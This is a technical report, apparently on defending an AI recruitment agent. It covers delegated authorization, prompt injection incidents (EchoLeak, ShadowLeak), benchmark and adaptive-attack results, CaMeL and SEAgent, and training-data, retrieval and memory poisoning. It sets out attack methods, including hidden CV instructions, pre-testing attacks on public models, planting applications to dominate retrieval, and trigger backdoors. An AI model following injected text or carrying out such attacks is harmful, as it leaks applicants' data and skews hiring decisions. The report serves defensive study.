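The agent's account can read 50,000 applications in the store, while the recruiter may read only 120. With a shared account, the recruiter can reach all 50,000 through the agent. If access is limited to the intersection of their permissions, the store releases a file only when both the agent and the recruiter have access to it.

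| Arrangement | Applications within reach | Share of the store |
|---|---|---|
| Shared agent account | 50,000 | 100% |
| Intersection of agent and recruiter | 120 | 0.24% |
| Intersection, limited to one vacancy with 40 of these applicants | 40 | 0.08% |

The shared account gives the recruiter access to 49,880 files they could not open directly, multiplying their reach by about 417. The intersection can also be smaller than either set. If the employer closed 15 of the recruiter's 120 files to the agent, perhaps because they concern applicants for senior management, the agent could open only the other 105 for this recruiter.

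Authorising each action at the service is an established measure. If the store can identify both the recruiter and the agent, this measure limits the agent to the intersection of their permissions.

### Token exchange

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, specify a way to give the store both identities:

1. The recruiter signs in, and the host program receives a token that represents the recruiter.
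2. The host program sends this token to the authorization server with a second token that represents the agent. It also specifies the service and the permissions it wants.
3. The authorization server decides whether this agent may act for this recruiter. The recruiter's token can include a "may_act" field that names the agents allowed to do so.
4. The server issues a new token for the store. Its subject is the recruiter, and its "act" field, short for actor, identifies the agent.
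5. The store checks the rights of both before it releases a file.

The specification's term for this is delegation. In impersonation, the new token identifies only the recruiter, so the store can't distinguish the agent from the recruiter. Impersonation occurs if the host program leaves out the agent's token in step 2, so the authorization server should refuse requests from agents that lack this token.

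The "act" field records who is acting but doesn't reduce anyone's rights. If the store ignores it and checks only the recruiter's rights, the agent can open all 120 files, including any the employer barred the agent from opening. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so the new token may keep working after someone revokes the old one. The new token should therefore be short-lived, and in the specification's example it lasts one minute.

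The difference is easiest to see in an audit. Suppose a recruiter asks for experienced payroll staff and the agent tries to open 135 applications, including 15 that the recruiter is not allowed to read.

| Log entry | Shared account | Token with subject and actor |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Not recorded | Recruiter 14 |
| Software | Recruitment agent | Recruitment agent |
| Result | 135 reads allowed | 120 reads allowed, 15 refused |
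| What an auditor can conclude | The agent stayed within its rights | A request by recruiter 14 led to 15 attempts outside that recruiter's rights |

The 15 refusals may have come from a badly phrased request, the recruiter's curiosity, or instructions hidden in a CV, so they don't prove an attack. But the company knows where to look, whereas the first log contains nothing unusual. The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved.

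Token exchange is established for one agent acting for one person, but it is less settled for chains of agents. When the recruitment agent passes a task to the scheduling agent, which then queries the HR database, the "act" field can contain a second "act" field for the earlier agent. Jones and colleagues allow the database to consider only the subject and the current actor in access decisions. The earlier agent is recorded for information only, which helps an investigator but doesn't restrict the scheduling agent.

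### The state of agent identity standards

Several proposals address this gap. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing specifications offer no consistent way to represent an agent that acts for a person across organisations. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) add that services have no common rules for preserving and validating a chain of actors, and propose six variants. Another draft, the *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), combines existing OAuth extensions with evidence of the user's consent. All three are working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF, and none is a standard.

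*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal that has got further, describes how agents can use OAuth and an existing architecture for identifying running software, without new protocols. According to the IETF's page for the draft, a working group has adopted it and continues the work under a new name. Adoption means the group considers the text a good starting point, not that it has approved it.

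In the United States, NIST is at an earlier stage. NIST (2026) sought comments on a concept paper about agent identity from 5 February to 2 April. It asked basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to issue and revoke the agent's keys. In Identiverse's conference programme, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports more than 600 responses and a planned demonstration project.

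A provider can't wait for these efforts to finish, and doesn't need to for a simple agent. The recruitment agent can have its own account, separate from every employee's, and use token exchange in its current form. Anything that depends on verified chains of several agents is experimental.

### Credentials for one task

Even with an intersection of permissions, the agent can open 120 files while it writes an email to one applicant. The host program can request a narrower token for each task. For an interview invitation, the token would cover only that applicant's file, and the host program would allow email only to the address in the file. If hidden text then told the model to quote another applicant's CV, the store would deny access to it.

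The host program must derive these limits from something the attacker can't write, such as the button the recruiter clicked. If the model decides which permissions a task needs, a malicious CV can influence that decision too.

MCP supports step-up authorization, in which a client starts with few permissions and requests more as it needs them. When a server refuses a request, it lists the missing permissions so that the client can ask for them. But the specification recommends that the client also keep requesting all its earlier permissions, so over a long day an agent could accumulate nearly every permission it has needed. And if a server doesn't specify which permissions a first request requires, the client asks for all those the server advertises. The host program should discard the token at the end of each task and start again with the minimum.

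Credentials limited to one task are an established mitigation for fixed tasks, such as sending an invitation, because they are ordinary short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. They are a partial mitigation for open-ended requests, such as "find out why we keep losing good candidates", because nobody can list the necessary files in advance.

### Where the intersection fails

The agent scores new CVs overnight, when no recruiter is present, so U is undefined. If the store treats U as empty, the agent can't work, and if the store ignores U, the agent can again access all 50,000 applications.

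Jones and colleagues allow the authorization server to issue a refresh token for use when the user is absent. The agent could use one to work all night with a recruiter's rights, but the log would show thousands of reads under the name of someone who wasn't working. It is better to give the overnight job its own identity and rights, with a named employee responsible for it. With 2,000 CVs a month, the job needs to open about 67 new files a night, run limited searches for comparison and record scores, but it doesn't need to send email.

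Intersection also can't prevent harmful acts within the permitted scope. An applicant who wants to see a rival's file is probably competing for the same job, so both files are likely to be among the recruiter's 120. The store would release the rival's file because the recruiter may read it, although the request came from the applicant. The intersection uses the rights of the person who started the task, even when the model is following text that someone else wrote.

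Sometimes an agent takes the right actions but gets a detail wrong. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL, a defence that fixes the sequence of tool calls before the model reads any outside text. In one test, a homeowner asked an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to that message, so the agent gave the attacker access. The homeowner had the right to grant access and had asked the agent to do so.

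Kaptein and colleagues describe a related problem. Ordinary access control doesn't consider an agent's earlier actions, so it misses harmful combinations of permitted actions, such as using the file reader and then the email sender. They propose rules for evaluating each action in light of the earlier ones. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

### SEAgent: mandatory access control for agents

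Ji and colleagues built and tested a system of this kind, called SEAgent. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to every component and the components can't change it. The system works as follows:

- **Labels:** Each tool, agent and document store receives labels in advance. A tool's labels cover, for instance, whether it reads or writes, how sensitive its action is and whether its output is trustworthy.
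- **Flow graph:** While the agent works, SEAgent records how information moves between users, agents, tools and stores.
- **Rules:** Before each tool call, SEAgent compares the graph with its rules and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. One rule blocks sensitive tools if an unverified agent appears anywhere earlier in the chain. This stops the attack on the smart lock, although the lock agent itself is trusted.

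On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded in 39% of cases against an unprotected agent and in none against SEAgent. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, attacks succeeded in 7% to 80% of cases against the unprotected agent, depending on the type of attack, and again in none against SEAgent. The policy checks took less than a hundredth of a second on average.

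These results are impressive but more limited than they look. Ji and colleagues had no large benchmark for confused deputies and demonstrated the defence on a single case, the smart lock. They also assumed that tools come from a trusted source, which excludes a malicious file converter. A language model drafted the labels, people checked and corrected them, and the labels stay fixed while the agent runs. The defence allows any flow that matches no rule, including harmful flows that nobody wrote a rule for.

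SEAgent's effect on usefulness varies by task. In one test, it blocked no harmless tasks that needed one or two tools, but about 5% of those that needed three or more. With its memory component on, the share of correct tool calls fell from 74% to 50% in two-tool tasks but rose in tasks with more tools. The tests with several agents measured speed and task success without enforcing any policies, so they don't show how often SEAgent would block legitimate cooperation.

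SEAgent is therefore an experimental measure, and its standard rules would not suit the recruitment agent. One of them blocks any moderately or highly sensitive write action that follows unverified content from outside. Every CV is such content, and recording a score that helps decide who gets a job is at least moderately sensitive, so the rule would stop the agent from recording any scores.

The company could have SEAgent prompt a recruiter for approval each time, but 2,000 CVs a month would mean roughly 100 prompts per working day. SEAgent can also allow a pattern permanently, which would end the prompts but open the route that a malicious CV takes. A narrower exception would let the agent record a score after reading a CV, while the host program still blocks email to anyone except that applicant. This would protect the rival's file but not the score, because the agent must be able to write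 the score after reading untrusted text.

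## Prompt injection

Because access rules can't protect the score, its protection depends on how the agent handles the text of a stranger's CV.

### No boundary between instructions and data

Database developers have already solved a similar problem. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so someone who types a fragment of SQL into a name field can make the database carry it out. This attack is called SQL injection, and the remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database fixes the meaning of the command before it handles that text, so it treats even a valid SQL command in the name field as a name.

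A language model has nothing like the placeholder, and tags around a CV are just more text in its prompt. Training can make the model more likely to ignore an instruction in a CV, but this is only a learned tendency, and unusual wording may get past it. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He warns in particular against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase. He advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, and to reconsider using a language model where they can't tolerate that risk.

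SQL injection has a clean remedy, but it still took a long time to bring under control. Researchers described it in the 1990s, and according to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL. Prompt injection has no such remedy yet. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, June 2026) reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel still considered it an "unresolved problem".

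### EchoLeak

In 2025 the security company Aim Security demonstrated this weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers used an email with planted instructions to make Copilot retrieve data from elsewhere in the company and send it out in a request they could observe. The recipient did not have to click on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study named after the vulnerability, describes the attack as the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system.

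Microsoft rated the severity of EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database independently rated it at 7.5. EchoLeak is evidence that such an attack works, but Microsoft fixed the vulnerability and reported no known exploitation against customers.

The attack needed text from a stranger, access to private data and a way to send data out. The recruitment agent provides all three through the CVs it reads, its store of applications and its mailbox. If the software company removes any one of them, the attack can't leak data even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

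A related vulnerability, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user connected it to Gmail. The agent sent the data out from the vendor's servers, so the user's browser and the monitoring on the user's company computers might have recorded nothing.

### Defences that rely on a model's judgement

**Training.** A model's developer can train it, using examples of planted instructions, to give the user's request priority over text in documents. The software company can't do this with a closed model, but it can choose a model that resists these attacks well. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models on documents with planted instructions and found that the choice of model mattered most. Attacks succeeded in 10.7% of cases against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against the older GPT-4o, and 84% to 90% against three small open-weight models. Claude Sonnet 5's rate was 5% or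 less for four kinds of attack, including 2% for data theft, so other kinds must account for most of its average.

In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, Zorz (2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. One danger is that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

**Classifiers.** A second model, usually a small one, reads each CV before the agent does and flags suspected instructions. Unlike the comparison of hidden and visible text described earlier, it can also catch instructions in the visible text. A classifier is easy to add to an existing agent, but it will flag some CVs that contain no such instructions.

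**Marking.** The host program can label untrusted text with special markers and tell the model to treat it as data, a technique called spotlighting. It can also repeat the user's task after the untrusted text, which is called prompt sandwiching. Both take only a few lines of code.

### What happens when attackers adapt

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated tasks mentioned earlier. Each test pairs a user's task, such as listing the participants of a meeting, with an attacker's goal, such as sending an email to a particular address. The agent encounters the attacker's text in something it reads while working on the user's task. AgentDojo then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

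The benchmark has a fixed set of attacks, and developers can tune a defence to block those without making it block new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. In its AgentDojo tests, a program proposed an attack, observed the agent's response, and used it to improve the attack, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. The study also included a competition with more than 500 human participants.

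Their results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model were as follows. The adaptive figure is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, and the median is calculated from those scenarios only.

| Defence | User tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive attacks | Median attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
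| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares its actions) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The other five did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, but adaptive attacks reached 96%. StruQ, which also relies on training, failed in every case tested, as did Data Sentinel, which checks whether a suspicious text distracts a model from repeating a secret key. RPO and Circuit Breakers, which are meant to stop jailbreaks, failed in at least 96% of cases. For most of the 12 defences, the attack success rates originally reported were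 near zero.

The classifiers show the trade-off between security and usefulness most clearly. PIGuard was the hardest to bypass, but the agent completed barely half as many tasks with it as without it. An employer would soon switch off such a filter. On this model, marking had almost no effect on either task completion or the success of attacks.

Spotlighting worked better on GPT-5 Mini, which was already more resistant. Adaptive attacks on this model succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and in 47% with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe that an attacker with a larger budget would do much better against this model too.

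People were better attackers than the program. Of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the participants together broke all of them and the program broke 69%. A provider that tests its agent only with automated attacks will probably overestimate the agent's security.

Training, classifiers and marking are partial measures. They stop careless attackers, who may well be the majority. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one component among others. A provider should not claim in its technical documentation that any of them prevents prompt injection.

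### How well current models resist

The security company Gray Swan ran a large public competition with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final reply.

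Developers now publish their own prompt injection figures. VentureBeat summarises the February 2026 figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) summarises the June figures for Claude Fable 5. For comparison, *INFUSE* (2026), an academic benchmark from October, gives an average over many models.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan competition | Claude Opus 4.5 (most resistant) | About 12,000 | 0.5% |
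| Gray Swan competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro (least resistant) | About 19,600 | 8.5% |
| Anthropic, coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 0% |
| Anthropic, operating a graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% |
| Anthropic, operating a graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | Up to 200 | 78.6%; 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| Anthropic, coding, adaptive attacks | Claude Fable 5 | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
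| INFUSE, no defences | Average of the models tested | About 21,500 in total | 19.6% |

These rates aren't comparable. The competition's 0.5% is an average over all attempts, including those by beginners. Participants still achieved 13 of 37 harmful goals against Claude Opus 4.5. They could also see the agent's whole conversation, which an outsider normally can't, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

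Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting but usually failed to resist them in another. A good result in coding is therefore weak evidence of how the model will handle CVs, so the software company has to test its own agent. The design of those tests should account for how the chance of a breach grows with repeated attempts.

Newer models mostly resist prompt injection better. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Claude Opus 5's on every prompt injection test in the card. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so a model that resists injected instructions may still comply with a malicious user, such as a dishonest recruiter. More independent figures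 should follow, since *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August and describes a bug bounty for attacks on agents in commercial use.

An applicant normally can't attack the employer's agent 200 times, let alone 800. The employer's only response may be an invitation or a rejection weeks later, which reveals little about why an attack failed.

However, applicants can test their attacks on a public model before applying. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models and found that the 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked in 44% to 81% of cases. Attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones, so an attacker would do best to practise on the most resistant model available. Anyone who can buy or try the recruitment software can also practise on the agent itself. The provider should assume that a few attackers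 will submit a CV they have already tested, even if most copy a line from the internet.

### Limiting what the agent can do after reading

The measures so far try to keep the model from following instructions in untrusted text. The alternative is to accept that it sometimes will and prevent those instructions from causing harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

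David C repeats a simpler rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. For example, an applicant may submit an application and answer emails, so a model that reads a CV doesn't need a file reader, a mailbox or access to other people's applications.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through CV screening as one of their ten cases. The naive design, in which one model reads all the CVs together, lets a hidden instruction promote its author or disparage everyone who worked for a certain company. They describe three safer designs:

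- **Search without reading:** The agent turns the job requirements into search queries and returns the CVs whose text is most similar. No language model reads the CVs, so there is nothing to inject into, but similarity is a crude way to judge people.
- **One model call per CV:** A separate call to a model without tools reads each CV and returns a score or fixed facts, such as years of experience. Ordinary code then ranks the candidates. A malicious CV can affect only its own entry.
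- **Summaries from a template:** One model writes a summary with blanks, using only the recruiter's question and the job advertisement. Other models without tools read the CVs and supply the values for the blanks.

The second design fits the recruitment agent best for monthly scoring because the steps are always the same. The host program can fetch the CV, request the score and record it, so no model needs to choose a tool.

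This design depends on limiting the output to a whole number from 0 to 10, which can't carry an instruction to the next model the way a free-text comment can. If recruiters want comments, the host program can show the comments on screen and keep them out of every later prompt.

In all three designs, a dishonest applicant can still improve their own ranking with a hidden instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that sending an impressive CV has the same effect. This comparison slightly understates the problem, because an interviewer can check a false claim about experience but may never learn that a hidden instruction raised the score.

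An agent built this way is less flexible. If an applicant writes "please use my new address", the agent can't act on the request, and an employee has to make the change. And it can compare candidates only on the facts the developers chose in advance.

Removing tools from the model that reads untrusted text is an established measure against unwanted actions, because it applies least privilege and the host program can't run a tool it doesn't offer. Removing them does not stop injected text from influencing the score. Authorisation at the service and limits on the server's network connections provide a second barrier if a developer makes a mistake.

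### CaMeL: planning without reading

Some tasks are harder to fix in advance. A recruiter might ask the agent to send the head of finance a summary of one candidate's payroll experience, and a different request would need different steps. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, lets a model plan such tasks without seeing untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works, and the recruiter's request would go through these steps:

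1. **Plan.** A first model, the privileged one, receives the recruiter's request and descriptions of the tools. It doesn't receive the CV.
2. **Program.** It writes a short program in the Python language that fetches the CV, extracts the payroll experience and emails the result to the head of finance.
3. **Run.** Ordinary software called an interpreter executes the program. It keeps the CV in a variable, which the privileged model can refer to by name but can't read.
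4. **Read.** Where the program needs to understand the text, it passes the variable to a second, quarantined model. That model has no tools and can only return a value, in this case the summary.
5. **Track.** The interpreter records which data each value came from and who is allowed to see it.
6. **Check.** Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these records with a security policy. The policy might forbid sending an applicant's data to anyone without the right to read it.

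An instruction in the CV to email a copy to an outside address reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send email. The privileged model has already written the program, so nothing in the CV can add a step to it.

A hidden instruction can still influence the steps already in the program. If the program invites anyone with five years' experience, an applicant can get an invitation by hiding an instruction in their CV that makes the quarantined model wrongly return "five". Such an instruction can also distort the summary that the head of finance reads.

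*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that, on AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and completed a comparable share of tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss of usefulness comparatively modest. Nasr and colleagues, however, write that designs like CaMeL noticeably reduce usefulness, and consider them suitable for only a limited set of tasks. They didn't attack CaMeL, because in most of their scenarios the plan is complete before the agent reads the attacker's text, so the attack is bound to fail.

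Both assessments can be right because the loss depends on the task. CaMeL can plan the summary for the head of finance, but it would struggle with "deal with whatever the applicants ask for in today's emails", because the right steps depend on text that must be withheld from the planner.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a gap that matters for any system with more than one agent. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider as well. The first two agents correctly handled this text as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user and emailed the data to the outsider.

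The recruitment agent hands candidates to the scheduling agent in this way. The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and another for data that the receiving agent's planner can't read. On an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Existing benchmark attacks evidently seldom exploit the gap, so the 0.2% doesn't show that CaMeL in each agent is safe against attackers who know about it. Multi-CaMeL reduced usefulness somewhat, but less so with more capable models.

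CaMeL and its extension are experimental measures. Both are designed to prevent injected text from adding steps to the agent's task, which is stronger protection than any classifier offers. However, the evidence comes from research benchmarks, and the two studies are not fully independent because Ilia Shumailov worked on both. A provider can keep strangers' text away from the model that has the tools without adopting the whole system.

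### Human confirmation

The host program can also require a person's approval before a sensitive action. In principle this stops any harmful email or database change, whatever the model has read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that in practice tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions, and that frequent requests defeat the purpose of automation.

Whether human approval works therefore depends heavily on the number of requests. A recruiter who spent half a minute approving each of 2,000 scores a month would need almost 17 hours, and few people would still be paying attention at the end. If the agent invites 60 candidates a month, approving the invitations at the same pace takes half an hour.

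The information shown to the recruiter matters just as much. The successful attacks in the Gray Swan competition typically left no trace in the agent's final reply, and Dziemian and colleagues consider the full record of an agent's actions too long for people to inspect in practice. On the confirmation screen, the host program should display the actual recipient, text and attachments rather than rely on the model's description of the action. It should also highlight anything unusual, such as an address that doesn't appear in the applicant's file.

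Human confirmation only partly protects against prompt injection. It works best for rare actions whose danger is visible, such as sending an email to an unknown address. Scores are harder to confirm, because a recruiter who sees "8 out of 10" can't tell whether it should have been a 6 without reading the CV.

### Better models or better architecture?

Experts disagree about whether more resistant models will eventually solve prompt injection. The case for optimism is that attacks are succeeding less often. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collected attacks, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. In Anthropic's coding test, the success rate fell from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Claude Fable 5. If this trend continues, successful attacks might become so rare that the drawbacks of restricting agents outweigh the benefits. A resistant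 model also protects the score, which no architecture can do.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) argues that attackers also benefit from progress in AI. In its tests, teams of AI agents wrote the attacks, and highly capable models were especially good at this. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's general capability and its resistance to prompt injection. They also found one attack template that worked, with small changes, in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that models share a weakness. Their paper calls for system-level defences, although its co-authors include staff of the model developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

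The case for architectural defenses is stronger at present, at least for securing an agent's actions. An attacker who keeps trying can eventually succeed even if each attempt is very unlikely to work, and one stolen mailbox can cause great harm. Better models also reduce the drawbacks of architectural defenses, as the trend with multi-CaMeL suggests, so a provider doesn't have to choose between the two.

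The disagreement affects what "resilient" means in Article 15(5). If better models are enough, a provider could show resilience mainly through measurements, such as a low attack success rate in a demanding test, repeated for every release. The dispute would then be over what rate is acceptable, and a rate acceptable in 2027 might not be in 2029. If only architecture is enough, a system is resilient when it limits the harm a fooled model can cause. An agent with unrestricted access to the mailbox would then fall short, even with an excellent test result.

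The wording of Article 15 supports combining architectural limits with model resistance, because it protects a system's "use, outputs or performance" from manipulation. Architecture can protect the agent's use, meaning what it does with its tools. A score is an output that has to depend on the applicant's text, so its protection relies on the model's resistance and on the people who check the result. On this reading, a provider needs to show both limits on the agent's actions and measured resistance for its scores. This is an inference from the text, and no authority will have to decide the point for recruitment agents before December 2027.

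### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose the software company adds a filter that catches 90% of hostile CVs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Of the 2,000 CVs that arrive each month, 20 are hostile because they contain hidden text.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile CVs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest CVs | About 20 | About 1,960 | 1,980 |
| Total | About 38 | About 1,962 | 2,000 |

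More than half of the flagged CVs contain no injection. The filter wrongly flags only one in a hundred clean CVs, but clean CVs are much more common than ones with injections. The agent must therefore never reject a candidate just because of a flag. For example, a CV that mentions prompt injection when describing a job in AI security could easily trigger one. If a recruiter spends five minutes on each flagged CV, the reviews take just over three hours a month, which is manageable.

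The filter also misses two hostile CVs a month, or 24 a year. Most contain only hidden keywords. Roughly 18 of the hostile CVs submitted each year contain instructions for the model, and about two of those would get past the filter if it catches them at the same rate as the rest. But the 90% catch rate presumably comes from a test with known attacks. If applicants adapt and the filter catches only half of the 20 hostile CVs a month, it would miss ten a month instead of two, with as many false alarms as before. Even at 90%, the two misses are likely to include the most carefully written CVs.

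The company should therefore design the rest of the system as if the filter had failed.

| What a missed CV might attempt | What stands behind the filter | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Email another applicant's file to its author | The model that reads the CV has no tools and sees no other file | Mistakes in configuration |
| Lower the scores of rivals | A separate model call for each CV, and ordinary code for the ranking | Rivals can still lose places to an inflated score |
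| Give instructions to the scheduling agent | The host program passes on only an applicant number and a choice of dates | Mistakes in configuration |
| Raise its own score | A resistant model, and a recruiter who reads every shortlisted CV | Some inflated scores |

The last row needs the most attention. A recruiter who reads the shortlist may notice that a candidate with a high score has little payroll experience and remove that candidate. By then, the inflated score may have pushed someone else off the list, and the recruiter won't see that person's CV unless the company also has people read a sample of rejected applications. These checks cover a CV only while the agent is scoring it. If they miss an injection and the CV enters the store at the end of the month, or the agent saves a note based on it, the injected text can return in a later task.

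## Poisoned training data, retrieval stores and memory

A CV that stays in the retrieval store or the agent's memory and keeps misleading the agent is one form of data poisoning. Attackers can also poison the model's training data.

### Where an attacker can tamper

Pre-training is a language model's first training, on a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning is shorter, later training on selected examples. Both change the model's weights, while a retrieval store and a memory change only what the model reads. In model poisoning, an attacker tampers directly with a finished model, or with an add-on for one, instead of with the training data.

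| Target | Who controls it | Who can get something into it | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | The model's developer | Anyone who publishes on the web | As long as anyone uses that model, unless later training weakens it |
| Fine-tuning data | Whoever fine-tunes the model | Contractors, or people whose records become examples | Until someone fine-tunes a clean model again |
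| Retrieval store | The employer and the software company | Any applicant | Until someone removes the document |
| Memory | The software company, through the host program | The agent, after reading a stranger's text | Until someone deletes the note and everything based on it |
| Downloaded model or add-on | Its publisher | Anyone who can publish or replace the file | Until the company replaces the file |

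The retrieval store and the agent's memory deserve most of the software company's attention, because a stranger can get content into them by submitting one application, and the company can secure them itself.

### What the 250-document result shows

Researchers used to express poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made attacks on large models look impractical. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the absolute number of poisoned documents matters more. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents made up of a normal passage, a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

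With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally. Such a hidden response to a trigger is called a backdoor. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the text in the largest model's training data.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own hiring records therefore can't count on a large number of clean records to offset the poisoned ones.

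The pre-training result covers only a simple behaviour, producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a complex one, such as a malicious action by an agent, would need more poisoned documents. They didn't test whether the backdoor survives the safety training developers do before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The researchers also put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, whereas an attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

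The study gives the software company a good reason to ask the model's developer about poisoning, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages could make the agent favour an applicant.

### Why five applications can outweigh 50,000

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that planting only five texts per targeted question in a store of 2,681,468 clean texts produced the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of those questions. According to *ShieldRAG* (2026), a planted text must rank among the passages that the search returns and then sway the model's answer. Neither step depends directly on the share of planted texts in the store.

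Suppose the recruitment agent compares each CV for the payroll job with five earlier applications from its store of 50,000. A firm that sells a payroll certificate submits five fake applications that all describe the certificate as the standard qualification in the field but contain no instructions to the model.

The search picks the applications closest in meaning to the query, so the five planted ones need only score higher than the best honest ones. The job advertisement is public, so the firm can write its applications to fit it. If the best honest applications have similarity scores of 0.79 to 0.83 and all the planted ones score 0.84, the model receives only planted applications. If the search picked applications at random, only about one query in 2,000 would return any of the five.

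| Planted applications | Share of the store | Share of what the model reads, if they rank first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.006% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 100% |

A larger store would not necessarily help. With 500,000 applications, the planted share would be a tenth as large, but the five planted applications would still fill every place unless some of the added ones matched the job better.

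### Poisoned memory

Early attacks on agent memory assumed a powerful attacker. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) notes that AgentPoison, from 2024, required direct access to the memory. A later attack, MINJA, used only ordinary queries and reportedly inserted its entries into memory in over 95% of attempts. However, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes the test conditions as largely idealised.

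Dash and colleagues studied a weaker attacker, who can only supply text that the agent will read. A job applicant is in the same position. Such text can enter memory in four ways:

- It tells the agent to remember something, and the agent obeys.
- The agent has standing instructions to save useful information, and the text looks useful.
- The agent summarises a long conversation to save space, and the summary includes the text.
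- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, which includes a step the text suggested.

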